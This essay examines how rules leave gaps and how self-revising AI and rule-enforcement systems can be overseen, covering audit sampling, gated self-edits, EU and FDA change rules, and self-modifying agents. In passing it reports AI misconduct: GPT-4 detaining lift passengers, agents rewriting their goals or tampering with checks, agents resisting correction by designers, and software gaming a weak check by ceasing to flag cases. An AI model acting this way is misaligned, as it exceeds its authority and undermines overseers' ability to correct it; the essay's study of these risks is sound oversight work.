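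The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same year by asking about a Second World War truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) lists it among the many variations that lawyers have since devised, along with ambulances, strollers and wheelchairs. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary, but a ban meant to keep the park safe and quiet has little to do with a monument. Fuller concluded that people rely on a rule's purpose even in cases that look clear. In another of his examples, a rule forbids sleeping in a railway station. One man nods off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The rule was probably aimed at the second man, although only the first is asleep.

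Fuller's reply makes a complete specification look even harder to write, because it would also have to state each rule's purpose. But the reply also offers a way to resist Hart's argument, since a purpose can settle cases that the words leave open. An electric wheelchair threatens neither safety nor quiet, so it can come in. This doesn't always work. A fast electric bicycle is quiet but dangerous, so someone has to decide whether safety or quiet matters more.

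Waismann's argument also applies only to words that describe the world. A list of number plates has no open texture, because a string of characters is either on the list or not. The list may not match well with what the council wanted, and a camera can misread a plate, but no new invention will make it unclear which plates are on the list.

### Why contracts have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) reach a similar conclusion from economics in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A complete contingent contract would set out the reward for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete because the parties can't think of everything, drafting takes time and money, and some facts can't be proved in court. Even a promise as specific as delivering 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. They argue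 that a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's actions, is incomplete for much the same reasons.

Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase is in its path. Nobody included vases in the reward function, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker hired on the same terms would walk around it, because law and custom add implied terms to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also need to draw on such outside norms.

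For enforcement software, this remedy of inferring what the instructions leave out looks a lot like the original problem. A worker who infers that she shouldn't break the vase is filling a gap in her own instructions, but a guardrail that infers what the company would probably want is doing so for rules that bind other people, who may never learn what it inferred.

The premise that nobody can cover every situation is convincing for open-ended work, but not for every task. A form with four yes-or-no questions has only 16 possible sets of answers, and a legislature could decide each one in advance. With 30 questions there are more than a billion, so deciding every case in advance works only for small, closed tasks.

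Parties can also leave gaps in a contract on purpose. They may expect to renegotiate once they know more, or expect a judge with better information to fill the gap later. Economists therefore also study who should have the authority to decide when a contract gives no answer. The parties can settle that in advance even if they can't foresee what the decision will be about.

### Rules that stop serving their purpose

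A rule can have a clear boundary in the wrong place. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article published by the Institute for Law and AI, defines governance misspecification as the unsuccessful use of a proxy in a legal rule. A proxy is a term or measure that stands in for what the rule-maker cares about.

In 1967, the Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". Shortly afterwards, it became clear that the Soviet Union planned to exploit a gap in the ban with a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit. Under the article's interpretation, the missile didn't violate the treaty because an object isn't in orbit until it has gone round once. A legal definition can also cover too much. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them in a way that included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance,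 and the legislature had to replace it.

American export controls on supercomputers used a speed threshold, which in 1991 was 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, the government raised the threshold, and by the end of 2000 it was 85,000 million, about 436 times as high. By then, buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the threshold no longer prevented anyone from getting powerful computing.

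The argument is that rule-makers need proxies because purposes are hard to enforce directly, that a proxy serves its purpose only while certain facts hold, and that new technology changes those facts. This is plausible, but the cases show only that a fixed scope can become the wrong one, not that scope can't be fixed. The treaty's boundary was sharp enough to show that the Soviet missile fell just outside it, and 195 million operations per second is as exact as a rule can be.

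A mismatch between a rule and its purpose doesn't always matter. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but it's much easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the rule still serves it, and updating the rule quickly when it doesn't. These measures all depend on someone with authority continuing to maintain the rule.

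### How often do AI judges disagree about a rule?

Companies now train AI models partly on rules written in ordinary language. In one method, Constitutional AI, a language model judges which answers best fit a list of principles, and its judgments become training data. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these judgments depend on the judge.

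In a single conversation, GPT-4 played a robot running a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After a passenger said the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. It later released them on the grounds that holding them longer would do more harm than good. Asimov's laws don't mention detaining anyone, but a broad reading of "harm" was enough to justify it.

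For their main experiment, He and colleagues adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude. They asked five other language models whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For two, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

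Small errors can produce a lot of disagreement on this measure. If five judges each make random, independent mistakes 10% of the time, they will fail to agree unanimously in about 41% of cases, even if the rule is perfectly clear. For that figure to reach 85%, each judge would have to be wrong about a third of the time, so for the worst rules the wording is probably to blame.

The researchers took the five rules with the most disagreement and told the judges how to read them, using 12 strategies based on the principles courts use to interpret statutes. Judges without such an instruction disagreed the most or nearly the most, although some strategies did little to reduce disagreement on some rules. Without an instruction, all five models used as judges tended to read rules broadly, which often brings more cases under a rule.

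Another approach was to rewrite the rules. A language model proposed new wordings for five rules, and the researchers selected versions that reduced disagreement among 12 simulated interpreters, all of them the same model following different strategies. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion is evenly split. If 11 of the 12 agree, it is 0.41. These are the averages over 5,000 conversations:

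| Subject of the rule | Original wording | New wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | must discourage and oppose | must not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | must respect | must not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | must respect | must not contain content that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
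| Threats to humanity | must minimize | must prioritize actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | must minimize | must prioritize actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three changes replace a duty to do something with a duty not to do something. A chatbot's recipe for bread clearly doesn't promote torture, but it's hard to say whether it "opposes" torture, since the subject never comes up. Much of the original disagreement was therefore probably about whether the rule applied. He and colleagues note that Constitutional AI has no explicit step for checking whether a rule applies.

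The new wording settles the question, but it also drops a requirement. A chatbot that describes a regime's torture chambers in neutral terms might break the old rule and comply with the new one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but this change looks substantial. The paper's discussion also treats it as a shift in meaning, though it swaps the old and new versions. He and colleagues accept that more consistent judgments don't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. Even if the new wording is easy to apply, it is an unenacted rule unless someone with authority approves it.

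### Deciding fewer cases

A designer can limit what the software does about vehicles even without settling what "vehicle" means. Suppose a city installs a camera and an automatic barrier at a park gate. The council has decided that people on foot may enter and cars may not, but it hasn't decided about anything else. One day there are 100 arrivals: 50 people on foot, 30 cars, 12 bicycles, 4 electric wheelchairs, 3 electric scooters and an ambulance.

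One design is "decide unless forbidden". The software decides every case except those the council has excluded, which in this example are only ambulances. Its programmer counted anything with a motor as a vehicle, so it admits bicycles but refuses motorised wheelchairs and scooters. The alternative is "abstain unless authorised". The software decides only about cars and people on foot, and refers everything else to a park keeper.

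| Design | Cases the software decides | Unenacted rules | Cases under those rules | Unresolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide unless forbidden | 99 | 3 | 19 | 1 |
| Abstain unless authorised | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The three unenacted rules are "admit bicycles", "refuse electric wheelchairs" and "refuse electric scooters". We could also describe them as a single rule about motors, so counting cases is more reliable than counting rules.

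The designs differ most when something arrives that nobody foresaw, such as a delivery robot. Software that follows "decide unless forbidden" applies its rule about motors and refuses the robot, while software that follows "abstain unless authorised" refers the case to the keeper. The second design only requires the council to list what it has already settled, which is much easier than listing everything it might one day want to stop the software from deciding. Programmers no longer have to fill gaps in the by-law, because the code can return "refer to the keeper" for any case the council hasn't settled.

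The keeper still has to decide the other 20 cases, which takes an hour and 40 minutes a day at five minutes each. At the same rate, reviewing the 98,915 holds that were waiting at Wisconsin's unemployment agency would have taken more than 8,000 hours. Delay can also do harm, because the barrier stays down until the keeper arrives. For the ambulance, abstaining therefore has the same immediate effect as refusing.

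The keeper will probably develop habits too, such as always turning scooters away. This may be acceptable if the council has authorized the keeper to settle such cases. Otherwise the keeper, instead of the software, is creating a rule that the council never enacted. And the software stops abstaining if it later learns from the keeper's decisions and starts to decide about scooters itself.

The council could avoid the queue by adopting a default, such as "anything that is not a car may enter". The by-law would then decide all 100 cases, so the keeper would not need to add any unenacted rules. But it would admit motorcycles and quad bikes, which the council may not have had in mind. Such a default closes every gap in the text, but the text may then serve its purpose less well.

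The zeros in the table also depend on the camera labeling objects correctly. If it labels a wheelchair with a rain cover as a small car, the gate will refuse the wheelchair without any person reviewing the case. Limiting the software to cars controls what it does with the label "car", but the camera still assigns that label, so open texture returns at this step. The designer can add an "unsure" label, but this helps only if the camera applies it to objects it would otherwise mislabel. Image classifiers can give wrong labels with high confidence to objects unlike anything in their training data.

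Stating a system's scope does not ensure that the system stays within it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short in testing on "staying within scope and authorization". At the park gate, a separate program should therefore check the label first and pass only cars and people on foot to the software that makes decisions.

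### Can a rule against change be changed?

A list of authorised cases offers little protection if the system can edit the list. The philosopher Peter Suber explored this kind of problem with Nomic, a game he invented in 1982 in which players take turns proposing changes to the rules. Some rules start as "mutable" and others as "immutable", but the immutable ones are only harder to change. Players must first vote unanimously to make an immutable rule mutable, and can then amend it like any other mutable rule. The rule that requires unanimity for this step also starts as immutable, and players can change it in the same way.

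Constitutions can have the same weakness. Under Article V of the United States Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but the article doesn't expressly prohibit amending that rule. Some lawyers have therefore suggested removing that equality in two steps, with one amendment to repeal the rule and another to change the Senate. Others regard this as an evasion that would defeat the rule's purpose.

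In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), Suber argued that a rule can lawfully authorise its own replacement even if the logic remains paradoxical, because legal authority rests on people's acceptance of rules and not on logical deduction. The Danish legal theorist Alf Ross had argued that it can't. Suppose a rule says that rules may change only by unanimous vote, and everyone votes to replace it with a rule that requires only a majority. The new rule gets its authority from the old one but contradicts it, and a sound argument can't have a conclusion that contradicts one of its premises. Another reply to Ross is that the old rule applied before the vote and the new one applies after it, so the two are never in force together.

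Software can change a rule without resolving the paradox. A program that requires a unanimous vote can count the votes, overwrite the rule and apply the new version from then on. A limit on change holds only if the system can't write to the place where the limit is stored, which is why Lenat moved part of Eurisko's code out of the program's reach. Only people with access to that code can then change the limit.

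### What a checker can guarantee

A designer can also let a system revise its rules but have a separate checker reject any update that lacks a stated property, such as "never decides about ambulances". This works only if the checker can determine whether an update has the property.

A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits what such a checker can do. It concerns properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

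No checker can always tell whether a program will ever issue a fine. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P with its output switched off and then, if P finishes, issues a fine. The new program issues a fine exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

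But a checker doesn't have to decide every case. It can reject any update it can't prove safe, though it will then reject some harmless ones too. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) describe a design of this kind, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. This requirement applies "abstain unless authorised" to the updates themselves.

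The other solution is to restrict the language in which the system writes its rules. Rice's theorem applies to languages that can express any program, including programs that run forever. A rule that only compares a few fields with fixed lists of values always finishes, and the number of possible events is finite. Six fields of eight values each give 8^6 = 262,144 possible events, so a computer can test a rule on all of them. VEPA's verifier depends on a restriction of this kind. The number of events grows quickly as designers add fields, but VEPA compares field by field, so it does not have to list them.

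A restricted language can't express everything a rule-maker might want. A rule about someone's third request in a month needs a field that counts requests, which a designer has to add. A proof also covers only what is in the fields. A checker can show that the software never decides a case labelled "ambulance", but it can't show that every ambulance will get that label.

### When does an agent keep its goal?

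Everitt and colleagues also consider whether an agent that can change its own goal has any reason to do so. They study idealised agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility. A utility function scores each step from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later steps. Some actions replace the agent's utility function with another.

One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives a score of 1 whatever happens. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and good play earns an average of 0.3 per step, for a total of 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 3. If the agent changes its goal, it will no longer have a reason to play well. It might then earn only 0.1 per step by the original goal, a total of 1, but it would earn 1 per step by the new goal, a total of 10. Whether the agent makes the change depends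 on how it calculates the value of doing so.

| Type of agent | How it values a change of goal | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the new goal | 3 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | By the current goal, assuming its behaviour stays the same | 3 | 3 | Indifferent, so may change it by accident |
| Realistic | By the current goal, taking its changed behaviour into account | 3 | 1 | Keeps it |

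Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy for its original goal, every later version it turns itself into will also act optimally for that goal. The proof assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. It doesn't rule out cheating, such as tampering with a chess program so that it reports a win.

An agent can also keep its goal without keeping its scope. A realistic agent whose goal is to find as many frauds as possible will keep that goal, but it may rewrite any of its rules, or start investigating people outside its intended scope, if that helps it find more. The theorem applies even less to guardrails such as LiSA and VEPA, which revise their rules through a language model and a set of filters and don't calculate the expected utility of each change.

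Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent would also resist its designers' attempts to replace a wrongly specified goal, because the replacement would make things worse by the agent's current goal. A council that amended its parking by-law would face the same resistance from a realistic agent whose goal was to enforce the old one.

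## How can anyone oversee a system whose rules keep changing?

If a city approves its parking software in January and the software then revises its own rules every week, the approval will still stand in March, but for a version no longer in use. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) describes this problem in safety law generally. Regulators certify that one version of a product meets the requirements, but a product that keeps learning may behave quite differently afterwards.

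Overseers of such a system have to notice that its decisions have changed, trace the change to a rule, and judge whether anyone with the power to make rules approved it. They can succeed at one of these tasks and still fail at another. An automatic alert about the Colombian cartoon didn't lead Meta to remove the image from its bank, and the Ombudsman knew about Robodebt's averaging but wrongly concluded that it was lawful.

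Tracing a change can be hard even for specialists. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases in which expert users can't explain why a new version of a system gives a different answer from the old one on the same input. Sometimes nobody recorded what changed, or the record is in another department or in a document the user has no time to read. Even a complete record can be useless to its reader, as when a loan officer learns that an overnight retraining shifted a model's weights.

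### How many cases does an auditor have to read?

The simplest way to notice a new rule is to read a random sample of decisions. If the rule affects a proportion p of cases, the chance that a sample of n cases includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3 ÷ p when p is small. A reviewer therefore needs to read 299 cases if the rule affects 1% of them, and 2,995 if it affects 0.1%.

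Reviewers can read an affected case without recognising that it is wrong. A badge holder's fine looks like any other if the file contains only "no badge found". If reviewers recognise only some of the affected cases they read, we have to multiply p by the fraction they recognise, and they need a larger sample.

| Share of cases the rule affects | Reviewers recognise all of them | Half of them | One in five |
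|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 14,978 |

One wrong fine could be an isolated error, so an auditor needs several similar cases before suspecting a rule. Even if the rule affects 1% of decisions, the auditor would have to read about 630 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least three affected cases.

An auditor also has to start a new sample after each update, because earlier decisions contain no evidence about the rules the update added. Checking 299 new cases after every weekly update means reading 15,548 a year, which takes about 1,300 hours at five minutes each. To catch rules that affect 0.1% of cases, the city would need about 13,000 hours a year, or roughly seven full-time staff.

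A rule that survives several updates gives the auditor more chances to find it. If the city decides 10,000 cases a week and the auditor reads 100 of them, the chance of seeing at least one case affected by a rule that applies to 1% of cases is 63% in the first week and over 99% by the end of the fifth. But by then the rule will have affected about 500 cases.

### Comparing the old version with the new one

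Engineers can instead keep a fixed set of cases with agreed answers and rerun it after every update. This takes little effort, and it catches any update that breaks a case in the set. But if a rule affects 0.1% of cases, a set of 1,000 randomly chosen cases has a 37% chance of including none of them. A set that includes none will miss that rule on every rerun.

Running the old and new versions on all recent cases works better, because reviewers only have to read the cases where their results differ. A new rule that affects 0.1% of 100,000 cases would change the results of 100. If most of those involve badge holders in hired cars, the reviewers have a good idea of what the new rule is, as well as knowing that it exists.

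Comparing two versions can't reveal a rule they share. Robodebt's averaging was there from the start, so two successive versions would have agreed on every unlawful debt. The comparison also can't reveal a rule about delivery robots if no case has involved one. If the software uses a language model, the same version may also answer the same case differently on two runs. Engineers can estimate this variation by running the old version twice on the same cases, but a rare new rule may be hard to distinguish from it.

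### A gate that checks each change

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) tested version comparison in a simulation of a bank's compliance screening. The software flags a case when a name search finds a listed type of result, such as an official designation or bad press, and the ownership stake involved is at least 25%. Partway through, the supervisor reinterprets this rule. In some runs the threshold rises, and in others certain kinds of press coverage no longer count. In the rest, the software must multiply stakes along a chain of companies, so someone who owns 40% of a firm that owns 50% of the customer now has a stake of 20% and falls below the threshold.

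After each of these changes, the old version flags too many cases. The software then chooses edits from a fixed list and proposes them for its own rules, and a gate tests each edit on about 8,000 past cases before it takes effect. An edit passes if it significantly reduces the kind of error that prompted it and causes errors in no more than 0.5% of the cases the current version decides correctly.

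Akhtyamov also ran the software with a weaker check, which accepted any edit that reduced the visible errors in the latest 500 cases. Analysts in the simulation review every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they see all the false alarms but very few of the cases the software wrongly cleared.

| Over 90 runs | With the gate | With the weaker check |
|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
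| Edits accepted | 144 | 550 |
| Accepted edits that increased errors on past cases kept from the gate | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with more than 10% of flags missed | 0 | 49 |

Under the weaker check, the software could reduce its visible errors by no longer flagging cases. In one group of runs, it ended up missing an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged. Its false alarm rate in those runs was 2.0%, the same as for a screen with the correct rule, so an overseer who watched only false alarms would have thought the update had worked.

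In one run with the gate, the software proposed to stop treating official designations as a reason to flag anyone. The change would have removed 287 false alarms but caused errors in 864 of the 6,696 cases that the current version decided correctly, so the gate rejected it.

The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The cases withheld from the gate were every other case from the same stream, and the same rule determined their answers, so an edit that passed on one half would almost always pass on the other, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. The simulation also used no language model, and its fixed list of edits always included the right one. The simulation shows that a gate can sort good proposals from bad ones, but not that software will come up with good ones.

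Like the safeguards in EvoPathBench, the gate blocked some improvements. In the hardest setting, it rejected the correct edit so often that only five of ten runs recovered. With a tolerance of 1% instead of 0.5%, all ten recovered.

When the past cases kept their old answers, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct one 470 times, because a correct edit counts as a mistake under the old rule. In the other runs, Akhtyamov gave the past cases new answers by applying the new rule to them. The software could search for an edit without help, but someone first had to write the new rule as code. That person faces all the choices the tachograph programmers faced, and if they get the rule wrong, the gate will favour edits that reproduce the mistake.

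Comparing two versions of the system can show that a decision has changed, but overseers need to check the decision against the authorised rules to tell whether it should have. In Akhtyamov's simulation the rule gives an answer in every case, so the experiment doesn't test cases the rules leave open, such as motorcycles, which the by-law doesn't mention.

### Logs, expiry dates and rollback

Akhtyamov's gate writes a record before any change takes effect, which includes what prompted the change and how the change performed in the test. Each record also contains a hash, a short code computed from its contents and the previous record, so the hashes no longer match if someone removes or reorders a record. The hashes matched in all 540 logs from the experiments, which contain 43,814 records in total.

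An overseer who notices a strange decision can use such a log to look up when the rule behind it appeared and why. But an intact chain proves only that nobody has tampered with the records. Because the simulation has no step in which a person approves anything, each record lists the gate's own account as the identity that deployed the change. The records contain test results but no evidence of the council's consent.

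A log also omits changes made outside it. If the software relies on a language model that another company hosts, that company can update the model without changing any rule in the log. Akhtyamov suggests keeping the model on a fixed version, recording what its tools return and regularly asking it a set of test questions. A log is less informative about a trained model such as the Dutch one. It can show which retraining preceded the longer waits for families, but not which combination of features caused them.

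An expiry date can end a bad rule even if nobody has noticed a problem with it. Suppose every rule the parking software writes lapses after 90 days unless the council renews it. The two-hour rule for motorcycles would come before the council within three months, and if the council did nothing, motorcycle cases would go back to the clerk. This wouldn't help the drivers fined in the meantime, and councillors who face 200 renewals at one meeting may approve them all unread. Some rules also protect people, so if a guardrail's ban on sending out medical files lapses, the guardrail should refer such requests to a person rather than allow them.

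Rollback restores an earlier version, which is easy when the software stores its rules as text, but it doesn't refund fines or remove the bad version's decisions from the files. If engineers later retrain the system on those files, the bad rule may come back. Chen and colleagues point out that one bad outcome proves a failure, but proving a recovery requires checking every place where the bad update could still have an effect. Rollback can also bring back a rule that is no longer valid if the law has changed since the earlier version.

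### Overseers change their standards too

All of these methods rely on people to say which decisions are right, and people's standards can change as they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this from a study of nine practitioners who used language models professionally. They worked with a language model's output for 100 tweets, and its usual task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities. They marked answers good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen used their marks to choose automatic checks.

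Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them at first rejected any answer that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that people can't completely settle their criteria before they start grading.

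The study was small, and its participants were free to change their minds because the criteria were their own. An auditor who checks fines against a by-law has less freedom, but auditors often have to apply words such as "reasonable" or "undue hardship", which puts them in much the same position. The participants also adjusted their criteria to fit what the model produced. If auditors do this, their standard can change along with the software, and they will keep finding that 97% of decisions are correct.

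Consistency is only a partial remedy. One participant twice marked an answer as bad just to match earlier marks. If those earlier marks had been wrong, this would have preserved the mistake.

Later work has mostly built on this finding instead of repeating the experiment. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool for people who discover their criteria as they go, but the tool's design assumes the finding, so it isn't new evidence for it. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) takes a more useful approach. Its participants rated research ideas in two waves that included the same control ideas, so the researchers could subtract each person's change on the control ideas from that person's ratings of new ones.

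An agency could check its auditors in the same way. If an auditor approves 90% of a set of old decisions in January and 96% of the same set in June, the auditor has become more lenient. If approval of new decisions also rose by six points over that period, the rise wouldn't be evidence that the software had improved. The method only works if the auditor doesn't remember the old decisions, and it can't measure leniency towards kinds of cases that aren't in the old set.

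Language models can grade far more decisions than people can, but they may not respond when the criterion changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations and answers the same but reversed the criterion for judging them. A judge following the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, yet the verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs in the Gemma test and 32.2% in the Llama test. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures. An automated auditor with the same weakness could keep approving decisions that follow the old by-law after the council has changed it.

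A model that acts as a judge can also change without warning. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated this by giving the same judge a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have thought that the system under test had got worse. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models that evaluate one another can agree while moving away from human judgment.

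### What the law requires when a system changes

The European Union's AI Act allows high-risk systems to change but requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the definition from Article 3(23) of the Act. A change made after the system goes on the market is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

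Article 43(4) has a special rule for systems that continue to learn. The European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the text from before an amendment of July 2026. In that text, a change to a learning system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The explanation on the Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must also have assessed the change during the initial assessment. To limit feedback loops, Article 15(4) requires providers of learning systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, as happens in the policing model when discoveries determine the next patrol.

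None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the definition of a substantial modification.

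A system already on the market before those dates generally doesn't have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason not to redesign old systems. It also raises the question of whether software that rewrites its own rules has changed its design or is only working as designed.

Suppose a benefits agency's documentation says that its software will retrain every month and wrongly refuse no more than 3% of applicants. One month the software learns to refuse people who leave a questionnaire unanswered, which affects 0.1% of applicants. This change is probably not a substantial modification, because the provider planned the retraining and the rate of wrong refusals stays below 3%. But it creates an unenacted rule. The legal test is whether the system still complies with the Act, not whether anyone adopted the rules it applies.

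The Act might not apply at all to some of the systems described earlier. Its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people, and that exclusion would probably have covered Colorado's decision tables.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the agency can authorise a plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes, such as retraining, without a new submission if it follows the plan's protocol and the results meet acceptance criteria set in advance. For example, the maker of fracture-detection software might get permission to retrain it for new scanners as long as it still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed set of images.

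*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) summarises the limits in the FDA's draft recommendations of April 2023, which the agency finalised in December 2024. Under the draft, a plan could cover new inputs, a retrained or redesigned model and slight adaptations of the intended use. It couldn't cover changes that introduced new risks or changes to the intended use, so someone still has to decide whether an adaptation is slight enough to qualify.

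These plans apply to medical devices, not to software that decides benefit claims or issues fines. American banking regulators revised their guidance on managing models in April 2026, but Akhtyamov notes that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI.

### Freezing the system between approvals

The strictest approach is to keep a system fixed until someone approves a new version. The system that runs is then the one people reviewed, and auditors can keep adding to the same sample because no update forces them to start a new one. Wisconsin's unemployment agency had a good reason to freeze its model, since retraining would have used the model's own results as training data. If a rule turns out to be wrong, the person who approved that version can answer for it.

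Ferrario and Hatherley reject halting updates because the world changes, and a frozen system gradually becomes less suited to it. In Akhtyamov's middle settings, a screen that nobody updated wrongly flagged 27% to 37% of the cases it should have cleared, compared with about 2% for a screen with the correct rule.

A fairer comparison is with a screen that people do update, but late. Akhtyamov assumed that they would need 2,000 cases' worth of time to install the correct rule. These are the average extra errors that each approach made, compared with a screen that had the correct rule from the start:

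| Reinterpretation of the rule | Human update after 2,000 cases | Self-revision with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 295 | 82 |
| Fewer kinds of press coverage count | 455 | 236 |
| Stakes multiplied along the chain | 293 | 228 |
| Stakes multiplied, hardest setting | 408 | 500 |

Self-revision does better in three of the four rows, but all four results depend on the assumed delay. Freezing would look much better if people needed only 500 cases, and far worse if they took nearly two years, as Colorado did with its rule about cancer patients.

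### Approving a range of changes in advance

The EU's exception for learning systems and the FDA's plans both let a regulator or provider approve a system together with an envelope, the set of changes it is permitted to make. Overseers examine the possible changes once, and the software can then adapt without waiting for further approval. This works well when the envelope is small. Akhtyamov's software could combine five kinds of search result, two ways of measuring ownership and a threshold that moved in steps of five percentage points, which gives about 1,300 possible versions. An examiner could run them all on past cases before approving any.

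Once a language model writes rules in free text, as LiSA's does, there are too many possible versions to list. Overseers then have to define the envelope by its results, such as a maximum error rate, and a rule that affects few people can fit within almost any such limit. Ferrario and Hatherley recognise that changes within the envelope can still matter to users. They suggest additional thresholds for telling people about them, but leave each provider and deployer to choose measures and limits that suit the system.

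Small permitted losses can add up, as with the badge holders' fines, unless the gate also compares each edit with the version people originally approved. Akhtyamov's gate doesn't, so ten edits could together cause errors in nearly 5% of the cases that the original version got right. However, no run with the gate accepted more than four edits.

It also matters who approves the envelope of permitted changes. For credit scoring and public benefits, Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a company could both set the envelope and approve it. An envelope is more convincing when an outside body has to approve it, as the FDA does with a manufacturer's plan.

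Despite these problems, an envelope seems the best of the three approaches for adjustments whose effects people can check in advance, such as moving a threshold within a stated range. It is much less suitable for new conditions. Before the software starts treating an unanswered questionnaire as a reason to refuse someone, for example, a person with the authority to adopt that rule should see it.

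### Letting the system govern itself within limits

Some engineers think even this is too slow. In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, Rahul Chandel describes a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets. Each new algorithm required weeks of legal and compliance review. He proposes "autonomic governance", in which software enforces changing policies, corrects violations and adjusts its own controls within limits that people have set. The software would log every decision and include kill switches and a route to human review.

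The case for letting such a system act before people review its decisions is strongest where a delay does more harm than a mistake. A fraud detector that waits days for approval to block a new kind of theft will let thieves take a lot of money in the meantime. At two million messages a second, nobody could read even a small fraction of the decisions before they took effect. Chandel writes that such systems have processed billions in value more reliably than manual review, but he gives no figures for comparison.

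A reader commented under the article that governance requires a separation of powers, and that Chandel's proposal is like letting companies write and enforce their own laws. Chandel answered that people would define the rules and the software would only execute them. It would handle routine compliance, and stop and call a person when a case was complex or the stakes were high. But software that only executes people's rules is hardly governing itself, so this answer gives up most of what makes the proposal distinctive. According to the article, the software would also "interpret" policies as they change. LiSA's language model was interpreting when it turned a complaint about a conference date into a rule for every professional.

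Albert and Brown (2024), in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, argue that nobody can program a machine to comply with every rule that might apply to it, and that people also use judgment about when and how far to follow a rule. They would prohibit some high-risk machine judgments, regulate the rest according to risk, and require human oversight. They accept that too much constraint would lose the benefits of learning, and they would require little oversight of a machine unlikely to go beyond its programming.

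Limiting what software may change is not enough by itself. In Akhtyamov's runs with the weaker check, the software chose from the same fixed list of edits as it did with the gate, but it still accepted 309 harmful ones because it judged them by the errors visible to it. Speed makes this worse, since a bad rule that affected 0.1% of messages on Chandel's platform would reach 7.2 million in an hour.

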